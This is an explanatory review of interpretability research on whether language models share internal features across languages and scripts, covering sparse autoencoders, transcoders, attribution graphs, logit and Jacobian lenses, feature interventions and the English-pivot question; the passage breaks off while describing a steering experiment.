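# Do larger language models share more features across languages and between text and images?

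## Features, layers and the tools that read them

Large language models predict how a text continues, and the widely used ones work in dozens of languages. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these models, including whether a model handles each language with separate parts or uses the same parts for all of them. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, answers in the language of the question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two possible explanations. Either a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" work in parallel, or all languages share a common core. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the three prompts and found mostly a common core, with language-specific parts that help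 choose the output word. They also found more sharing in Haiku than in a smaller model. Whether larger models in general share more of their internal features, across languages and between text and images, is disputed.

A model does not receive words. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, from a fixed vocabulary. Haiku's tokenizer breaks the French "contraire" ("opposite") into several pieces, and two translations of the same question may have no token in common. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the dimensions for Meta's Llama-2: the version with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the version with 70 billion has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192. A layer never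 overwrites the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

vector after layer *j* = vector before layer *j* + *f*ⱼ(vectors at this and all earlier positions)

Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so it serves as the model's shared memory. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), made of simple units called neurons, transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The residual stream starts with little more than the identity of the current token and holds a prediction by the last layer. When a model answers a French question in French, the residual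 stream in the layers between may represent "opposite of small" in a way that is not specific to French.

### Why a feature need not be a neuron

A single neuron usually doesn't correspond to a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so it is unclear whether to count it as a Korean neuron. This neuron is not unusual. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. A short explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under two per cent.

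One explanation is superposition. A network can use more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many neurons. These directions are almost but not exactly at right angles, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This effect is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the trade-off between storing more features and avoiding interference in tiny networks, one of which had five features to store in only two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them, despite the interference. Languages fit this second condition well, since most passages contain no Korean, for example.

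A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that is active when the input or output has a particular property. The property may be as narrow as one word or as broad as smallness. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and the one they had in mind refers to model size, since it defines a feature as roughly anything that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large model.

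### Dictionaries and graphs

To find these directions, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. The sparse autoencoder does its work in two steps. An encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, setting negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

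Here **d**₁ is the direction of the first feature, *f*₁ is its strength on this input, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation samples to break a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of them far easier to interpret than the neurons.

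The researchers chose the dictionary size of 4,096, and they also trained dictionaries with as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 entries on the same layer. They left open whether a model in some fundamental sense consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Any later count of "shared features" has the same uncertainty, because it counts entries in a dictionary whose size somebody chose.

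A sparse autoencoder describes the state at one point in the model but not how a layer turns its input into its output. To capture that step, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again using a few active features, so researchers can replace the MLP with it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs from that layer onward. For Haiku, they used up to 30 million features. The largest transcoder they trained for an 18-layer test model led to the same next token as the original MLPs on only 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

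Researchers can use a transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features caused which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. They run the prompt, hold the model's attention patterns fixed, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. To find the strength of each arrow between two features, they multiply the activity of the source by the weight of its connection to the target. Because attention is fixed, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of the arrows pointing at it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph to keep those with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

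Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this limitation with the antonym prompts, where a crucial step from "antonym" to "large" seems to pass through attention. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases were selected from the successes.

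### Reading a middle layer in words

Lenses turn a middle-layer vector directly into words, without a dictionary of learned features. The logit lens applies the unembedding step to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This is possible because the residual stream has the same length at every layer. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end, which is sometimes false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including the multilingual BLOOM.

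The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small adjustment at each layer until the early reading matches the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to know whether Llama-2 passes through an English stage before producing a Chinese word. Training the adjustment to match the final Chinese word would erase that stage from the reading.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a different correction in 2026, the Jacobian lens, which rests on cause and effect. Nudge the residual stream at one layer and position, and the final vectors at that position and at every later one will shift a little. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in a final vector moves for each number in the nudge. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts, which leaves one matrix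 **J** per layer, and apply that matrix to the residual stream **h** before the unembedding matrix **W**:

reading = softmax(**W** · norm(**J** · **h**))

The norm step only rescales the vector. If **J** is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to produce a word, now or later, from how it uses a concept in one particular context. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. They diverge in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens still produces legible words, but in roughly the first third of the model its readings are mostly noise too. The basic Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a word that is one token in English and three in another language gets a direct reading only in English unless researchers extend the method.

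### What an intervention adds

A feature can be active, or a word can appear in a lens, without affecting the answer, so researchers test for an effect with an intervention. They alter the model's internal state while it is running, by switching a feature off, strengthening it or swapping it for another, and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This check is essential for attribution graphs because they describe the stand-in, and only an intervention tests the original model.

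Anthropic's researchers ran a similar experiment on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens and a Chinese version of the antonym question. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大 ("big"). When the researchers replaced the directions for those two English tokens with the directions for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

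Another of their experiments shows that a word can appear in the lens whether or not it affects the model's output. They gave the model several tasks on each of eight short passages whose language was evident but never named. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens on every task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

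### Three meanings of scale

The word "scale" can refer to model size, the amount of training or the data mix. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The amount of training is the number of tokens the model processes while learning. The data mix is which languages those tokens come from, in what shares, and whether they include images. Developers tend to change all three at once. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, lists 2 trillion training tokens for the model with 2 billion parameters and 13 trillion for the one with 27 billion. If the larger model shares more features, this comparison cannot show whether the extra parameters or the extra text caused it. The models with 2 and 9 billion parameters also learned by distillation, which means imitating the probabilities a larger model assigns to each next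 token, while the largest learned from the text itself.

Google added images and more multilingual text to the training data for Gemma 3 (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Comparing the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 therefore holds size roughly constant while the data mix changes, though only the Gemma 3 model was trained by distillation. Describing the mix requires both each language's share of the data and its number of tokens. Chinese makes up only 0.13% of Llama-2's training data, but Wendler and colleagues calculate that this is still 2.6 billion tokens.

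Some researchers have deliberately separated these factors. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-controlled series for studying size, with models in eight sizes built for research and trained on the same data in the same order.

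| Model family | Parameters | Training tokens | Data mix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion at every size | English | Biderman and colleagues |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion | 89.7% English | Wendler and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | mostly English | *Gemma 2* |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | more multilingual text than Gemma 2, plus images | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |

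Biderman and colleagues deliberately trained Pythia on English text. They considered a multilingual corpus, but did not feel qualified to judge the quality of the existing ones, and found no multilingual dataset as widely used as the English one and no comparably thorough set of tests. This makes Pythia poorly suited to studying languages, although it is the best series for isolating the effect of size. Researchers have still found neurons for French and German in Pythia and in GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters.

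Compute requirements also keep much of the work on small models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which used Pythia, puts a single training run for a model of 30 to 70 billion parameters at 20 to 40 GPU-hours, too much for an experiment that needs many runs. It also notes that academics cannot do controlled experiments on models like GPT-4 at all. The tools require a lot of compute too, since each model needs its own transcoders. Among the models that Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list as supported by an open library for attribution graphs, the largest is Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

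So much of the detailed knowledge about features comes from models that are small, mostly English, or both. What these small models show about shared features may not hold for large ones. In Pythia, for example, Biderman and colleagues found a link between how often a term occurs in the training data and how well the model does on tasks involving it, but the link emerged only in versions with 2.8 billion parameters or more and was largely absent in smaller ones.

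## What makes a feature independent of language

Researchers may call a feature "multilingual" because of when it is active or because of how it affects the output. A feature's activity is independent of language if the feature is active for the same meaning in several languages and inactive on unrelated text in those languages. Without the second condition, a feature that is active on everything would qualify. A feature's effect is independent of language if changing the feature changes the meaning of the output in the same way in each language. For example, strengthening a feature for largeness should make "large" more likely in an English sentence and "grand" more likely in a French one. A fully language-independent feature meets both definitions. A language-specific feature is active, or has its effect, in only one language or script.

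Activity is much cheaper to measure, since it only takes running texts through the model and recording which features respond. Harrasse and colleagues, for instance, ran 600,000 short sequences in five languages through their models and gave each feature a multilingual score. If *p*ₗ is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language *l*, the score is the entropy of those shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

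score = −(Σₗ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ) / log 5

A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1. The score doesn't depend on what a feature means, so a feature for line breaks could score close to 1. It doesn't depend on the feature's effect either. Measuring effect takes a separate intervention for each feature in each language, so counts that cover a whole dictionary tend to measure activity instead.

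### Active in every setting, but not with the same effect

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that make a model start translating a text rather than commenting on it or giving advice about it. They searched a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in four settings: English into Chinese with English instructions, Chinese into English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese into Japanese with instructions in either language. To pass, a feature had to be strongly active in more than 60% of cases at a boundary in the prompt, such as the token just before the source text. Switching it off also had to shift the model's internal state in nearly the same direction on every prompt. In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting, and 22 passed in all four. The final count for Gemma 3 was also 22,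 by coincidence.

These 22 features look like language-independent translation features, judging by their activity. To test their effect, the researchers switched each one off or doubled it at the last token of the prompt in 862 new examples. They scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The unaltered models scored between 62 and 78 in these settings. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when switched off, and one feature in each model did so consistently. The table shows the change in score for that feature in Gemma 2 and for two of the 21 others, with numbers from Nguyen and colleagues.

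| Gemma 2 feature | Change | English to Chinese, English instructions | Chinese to English, Chinese instructions | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instructions | Chinese to Japanese, English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, no. 5717 | doubled | +4.61 | +2.33 | +5.22 | +3.66 |
| | off | −5.85 | −0.49 | −3.96 | −4.79 |
| Layer 2, no. 15089 | doubled | +0.06 | −0.29 | −0.92 | +0.31 |
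| | off | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.44 | −0.18 |
| Layer 25, no. 348 | doubled | −1.96 | −19.72 | −4.52 | −8.70 |
| | off | −8.82 | +2.96 | −8.74 | −12.07 |

Most of the rejected features, like the one in layer 2, are reliably active when the model is about to translate, but changing them does little in any language. The feature in layer 25 fails because its effects, though large, depend on the languages involved. Switching it off lowers the score by almost nine points for translation from English into Chinese and raises it by three points in the opposite direction. Counting how often each feature is active would not distinguish the three features.

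The feature in layer 10 kept its effect in all 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language that the researchers tried, including some with no English. Its counterpart in Gemma 3 clearly failed in only one, Arabic into English with Arabic instructions, although several of its gains elsewhere were too small to be significant. Without intervention, 35.6% of Gemma 2's answers to the English-to-Chinese prompts were not in Chinese or not clearly so. Doubling the feature cut that to 21.9%, and switching it off raised it to 52.9%. The feature had almost no effect on summarising or picking out names, so it seems to start translation specifically. However, the researchers changed one feature at a time, and some of the 21 others may matter in combination.

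Changing a model's activations can also have an effect that no feature reproduces. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took prompts that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 translated well and copied the residual stream at their last token, one layer at a time, into prompts that it translated badly. When the donor prompt asked for English, copying around layers 15 to 17 of 34 usually switched the output to English. In the earliest of these layers, it made no difference whether the donor contained the same sentence or an unrelated one. Adding a single direction to the residual stream worked about as well, but no set of sparse autoencoder features reproduced the switch. In later layers, features clearly distinguished closely related target languages, but altering the last position did not change the output language, perhaps because the model by then also holds that choice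 at other positions.

A stricter version of the effect test checks whether a feature's value in one language can replace its value in another. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school maths problems in six languages, and kept the problems that a model got right in all six. They took the features active in two languages at corresponding points, replaced the values in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If a feature does the same job in both languages, the probabilities should barely change.

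Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of autoencoders, with an extra reward for using similar features to represent translations of the same problem. Similarity between languages rose at nearly every layer of every model. The swaps became less disruptive at every layer tested in two Qwen3 models, but more disruptive at all 16 layers tested in Gemma 3, where ordinary autoencoders already gave 87–96% overlap between languages. So researchers can raise a measure of overlap by changing how they train the autoencoders, without making the features more interchangeable.

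### The antonym circuit

In a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers went beyond counting active features and intervened on each part of the computation. According to Anthropic's summary, the same features for smallness and oppositeness trigger a concept of largeness in each language, and the model then puts that concept into the language of the question. The attribution graphs show the steps.

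The French prompt is `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, and the model has to supply the next word. Early layers combine the pieces of "contraire" and activate features for oppositeness that are not specific to French. On "petit", features for small size are active. At the final position, antonym features become active in the middle layers, followed by features that promote words for "large". Other features at that position detect the language from cues such as a quotation mark that opens in French text, and determine whether the answer is "large", "grand" or "大". The researchers therefore divide the circuit (the features and connections that produce the answer) into an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and an output language. They then swapped each of the three parts while leaving the other two unchanged.

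To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the antonym features at the final position and activated synonym features, taking both sets from English prompts. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language, whether English, French or Chinese. As the graph predicts, the features for "large" later in the chain weakened, while the earlier features did not change. To change the operand, they replaced the size features on the word "small", "petit" or 小 with heat features from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. To change the output language, they replaced the language-detecting features in the first few layers with those for another language, and the model answered in that language.

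Features from English prompts thus had the same effect in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the effect is shared. But the researchers swapped features in groups, so the evidence for single features is weaker. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature may therefore be active in three languages but have much influence in only one or two. More than 10 features may have a shared effect, though, because pruning removes features just below the threshold even if they still have some influence.

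The synonym swap also required unnaturally high feature strengths. The researchers set the synonym features to about six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about four times. Such strengths can put a model into states it would never reach by itself, and needing them suggests that the chosen features carry only part of the signal. But the answer changed at a similar strength in all three languages, whereas French and Chinese should have needed higher strengths if the features had worked mainly in English. The effect is still not perfectly equal across languages, because the features for "large" tend to promote English words more strongly than others, which makes English something like the default output.

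The original graphs could not explain the step from "small" to "large", which passes through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap four months later. An attention head, one of a layer's units for moving information, computes a score for each pair of positions by combining their two residual-stream vectors with a fixed matrix **W**. Since a sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

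score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ *g*ⱼ (**d**ᵢᵀ **W** **d**ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of a feature at the position that receives information, *g*ⱼ is the strength of a feature at the position that supplies it, and **d**ᵢ and **d**ⱼ are their directions. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the score.

For the French prompt, a small set of heads converted "small" to "large". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the receiving side of those heads, the model became much less likely to answer "large" in French and began to predict words close to "petit", such as "faible" and "peu". Suppressing the "adjective" features on the supplying side had a similar but smaller effect. They traced this step only in French, so it is not known whether the same heads perform it in English and Chinese. Hanna and colleagues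 point out that an attribution graph records how a model handled one prompt, not a general procedure. The evidence for the antonym circuit comes from one pair of adjectives in three languages.

### Grammar across 23 languages

Grammar allows a broader test because many languages mark the same few categories, such as number, gender and tense. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) studied how Gemma 2B makes a verb agree with its subject in English and Spanish. In both languages, the model relies mainly on one attention head that writes a singular or plural signal into the residual stream, and on a small set of neurons in the last layers that read that signal.

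Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the question to 23 languages and two models of 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for those 23 languages. For each combination of concept and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations of a middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each feature influences each probe:

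effect on the probe ≈ (∂*m*/∂*a*) × (*a*′ − *a*)

The derivative measures how fast the probe's score *m* changes with the feature's activation *a*, and *a*′ is the activation on a contrasting input. The approximation estimates the effect of every feature at once, whereas exact interventions would need a separate run for each feature.

The researchers kept the 32 most influential features for each concept in each language and compared the lists between pairs of languages. The overlap, meaning the share of features on either list that were on both, reached 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it. Overlap was about the same in the two models, with a few exceptions such as negation, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages in the training data.

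They then removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, which lowered the Llama-3 probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounts for most of what the probes use. The experiment shows that removing these features affects the probes, which are classifiers the researchers attached to the model, but it doesn't show whether removing them changes what the model writes.

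To test the effect on the model's own output, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama-3-8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at a multiple of its highest natural value. They tried to change present tense to past, singular to plural, or masculine to feminine. One feature was often enough, and changing it rarely affected the other grammatical categories, but for some concepts one feature usually failed. The researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some settings produced nonsense. Some features strongly affected the probe but had no comparable effect on the translation, so a claim about a feature's effect has to specify which of the two was measured.

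"The same meaning" is also a difficult criterion to apply to grammatical features, because translations can differ in grammar. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and the same noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. A feature for feminine gender may therefore be active on the French word for an object and inactive on the German one. It would fail a comparison of translated nouns even though it responds to the same grammatical category in both languages.

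### Look-alike words, numerals and scripts

When two languages spell a word alike, a feature that is active on both versions may be responding to their shared meaning or to their shared spelling. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one at the start of the smallest Gemma 2 model with the automatic label "circuit". When active, it lowers the model's scores for the English words "circuit" and "circuits" and for "circuito" and "circuitos". It might respond to the concept or just to a string of letters. A response to spelling is plausible so early in a model, because Harrasse and colleagues found that early-layer features they had taken for markers of a language often responded to a single token.

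Words that look alike but differ in meaning would show whether a feature responds to spelling or meaning. "Coin" means a piece of money in English and a corner in French, so a feature that responds to it in both languages is probably responding to the spelling. The opposite test uses translations that share no tokens, as the antonym prompts do.

Numerals are harder to judge, because "1945" is written identically and means the same thing in English, French and often Chinese. A feature for it will be active in all of them even if the model has not linked the languages. Some number features respond to more than the digits on the page. Haiku has one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active in plain sums and also in citations, where the model calculates a year of publication from a journal's volume number and founding date. When Anthropic's researchers swapped it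 for the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature has the same effect in different contexts. Testing whether it works across languages would require number words such as "six", "sechs" and 六.

The choice of tool also affects which features are found for numerals. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. According to Hanna and colleagues, transcoders can split such a shape into separate "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. A count of shared number features would then depend partly on how the transcoder had split the helix.

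Some features don't fit clearly into one category. Neuronpedia gives two automatic labels to one feature in a late layer of the same small Gemma 2 model. One label describes Spanish and French articles and prepositions plus the English "the", which would make the feature a grammatical one shared by three languages. The other is "Foreign language text", which would make the feature a marker for text that is not in English. Language models generated both labels from the feature's behaviour on sample text, so neither label establishes what the feature does in languages missing from that sample.

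People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. This makes Serbian an unusually clean test of both features and labels. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 sentences through the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a reworded version of each. For each pair of texts, Karne divided the number of features active at the last token of both by the number active at the last token of either, then averaged the result over all layers.

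| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | script | 0.73 |
| English and reworded English | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English and reworded Russian | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

Changing the script replaced fewer active features than rewording an English sentence did. Sentences that shared only their meaning still had three times as much feature overlap as unrelated sentences. Script did make some difference, because the overlap between versions of a sentence in different scripts was below 1.

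Karne then selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version, and whose automatic label named a topic. At layer 53 of 62, these features were inactive on a reworded English sentence 7.3% of the time. They were inactive on the Serbian version 25.6% of the time in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. One feature, labeled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Another, for diseases, was inactive on a sentence only in Latin-script Serbian. The rates for the two scripts were nearly equal at layer 16 and diverged deeper in the model.

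The two Serbian versions have the same meaning, so the gap must come from how the model handles the characters. Karne attributes it to the amount of training text. Russian accounts for about 6–7% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, split an estimated 70:30 between Latin and Cyrillic script. The features become less reliable in the same order, from Russian to Latin-script Serbian to Cyrillic Serbian. When a feature fails to respond, the model may still represent the concept through a more general feature. The study also measured only the features' activity and did not intervene on any of them. By that measure, independence of language is a matter of degree, since a feature can respond reliably in both English and Russian but still miss a third of the cases in a rarer script.

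## English as an internal language or a shared concept space

A feature that responds to one meaning in many languages may still be tied more closely to one of them, most likely English in most models. In 2023 an Estonian news site told its readers that a language model thinks in English and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. Wendler and colleagues cite this as an example of what many people, including researchers, seemed to take for granted. The idea is plausible because English dominates the training text and models often do better on a foreign-language question if they first translate it into English. It is a separate question whether models also translate into English internally when nobody has asked them to, and there are three main answers.

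There are three views of how a model handles different languages internally, and they make different predictions. According to the English pivot hypothesis, the model converts its input into an English form, works on that, and converts the result back. A second view is that the model works in a concept space that belongs to no language. A third, intermediate view is that it works with concepts, but these lie closer to English words than to the words of other languages.

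| View | Words a lens shows in the middle layers | What else the middle layers hold | Interventions built from different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | English, for every kind of word | little beyond the English wording | those built from English work best |
| Language-free concepts | no language ahead of the others | much that no word expresses | all work equally well |
| Concepts closer to English | English ahead | much that no word expresses | all work, but English ones work better |

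### English before Chinese in Llama-2

Llama-2 suits the question because 89.7% of its training data is English, yet it can answer in other languages. For their test, Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belongs to one language. This rules out many tokens, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. They searched the model's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and found 139, mostly nouns. For these words, the logit lens directly gives the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English translation at every layer.

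The experiments used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" ("flower"), so the next token should be 花. In the repetition task, the model copies a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it fills in the word missing from a description, such as the word for something that grows in gardens and that people give as a gift.

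In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply. It then falls while the Chinese word's probability slowly rises, overtakes it and spikes in the last five layers. The researchers repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, excluding words that begin with the same token as their English translation, and the English word's probability again rose first.

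For the 70-billion-parameter version, they divided the process into three phases. The table includes the entropy of the lens's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The maximum entropy is about 15 bits because the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

| Layers of Llama-2 70B | Entropy | Token energy | Language ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
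| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how much of the residual stream matters for choosing a word immediately. If **h** is the residual-stream vector and **u**ₜ is the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to token *t*, then

token energy² = (average of cos²(**h**, **u**ₜ) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(**u**ₛ, **u**ₜ) over all pairs of tokens)

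The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A vector that resembled a typical token direction would score about 100%. A low score means most of the vector points in directions that would have little effect on the next word if the model stopped at that layer, though later layers may still use them.

The low token energy in the English phase is the main argument against a literal translation step. Token energy rises only when Chinese becomes more probable than English. If the model had simply replaced "fleur" with "flower", one would expect the vector to look more like an English output, and token energy to rise as soon as English became the most probable language. Wendler and colleagues therefore favour the third view. They suggest that the middle layers represent a concept along with context and information about the target language, and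 that the lens ranks English words highest because they lie closest to the concept. But they infer this concept space mostly from what the lens doesn't capture, and they acknowledge that they know little about its structure.

In Llama-2, English rose before Chinese at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained all three versions on the same amount of text with the same mix of languages, so this is close to a controlled comparison of size. The study is evidence that Llama-2 leans towards English, but not that this lean, or the sharing of concepts between languages, grows with size. It did not count shared features, so it cannot rule out such a trend.

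### Content words and grammatical words

Predicting one noun is an easy case, because there is only one correct answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models continue open-ended prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* For each word a model wrote, they listed the English words that the logit lens decoded from the intermediate layers and had GPT-4o pick the closest match. If the match was an exact translation or a close synonym, they counted the word as having passed through English. They checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

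In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English equivalents for "du" and "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared in the lens several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("grow"), so the model may select some words in an English-like form well in advance. Across the generated sentences, the lens often showed English equivalents of nouns and verbs before the model wrote them. It rarely did so for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as the Dutch "water", can't show whether the model used English.

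This is hard to reconcile with a full translation step, since an English version of the sentence would include "the" and "of". The model may instead make a choice specific to the language it is writing in. In French, for example, the choice between "le" and "la" depends on the noun's gender, and English has no equivalent choice. The finding is compatible with the grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in 23 languages, although Schut and colleagues see a conflict. A feature for "plural" or "feminine" can work in many languages without corresponding to any particular word, in which case the logit lens would show no word for it.

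In Schut and colleagues' figures, the four models differed considerably. The contrast is widest for Mandarin, because it is one of the main training languages of Aya-23-35B but not of the others.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 (English) | 71% |

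Aya-23-35B and Gemma-2-27B are fairly close in size, so the 30-point gap between them suggests that training languages matter, although the models differ in other ways too. Schut and colleagues add that size may matter, because Mixtral-8x22B, which they class as smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, passes more words through English even though French and German are main training languages of both. However, Mixtral has about 141 billion parameters in total, so it is smaller than Llama only when counting the roughly 39 billion it uses for each token. Aya-23-35B has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B and still relies on English less.

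Schut and colleagues also suggest that small models share more of their representations between languages, while large ones have room for separate versions. Anthropic reported the opposite trend for Haiku. Schut and colleagues' suggestion depends on comparing their results with studies that used smaller models and different tasks, so it is better read as a hypothesis than a measured trend.

#### Steering with English and with other languages

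Their second experiment intervened on the models. To make a model write about love, for instance, they took the average internal state for sentences about love and subtracted the average for sentences about hate. They then added the resulting vector **v** to the residual stream at one layer, with a strength γ:

**h** → **h** + γ**v**

A second vector, built in the same way from two languages, pushed the output towards the desired language. The experiment covered 72 target words, with ten prompts and ten example sentences for each word in each of five languages. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared in the output and the text did not become nonsensical or repetitive.

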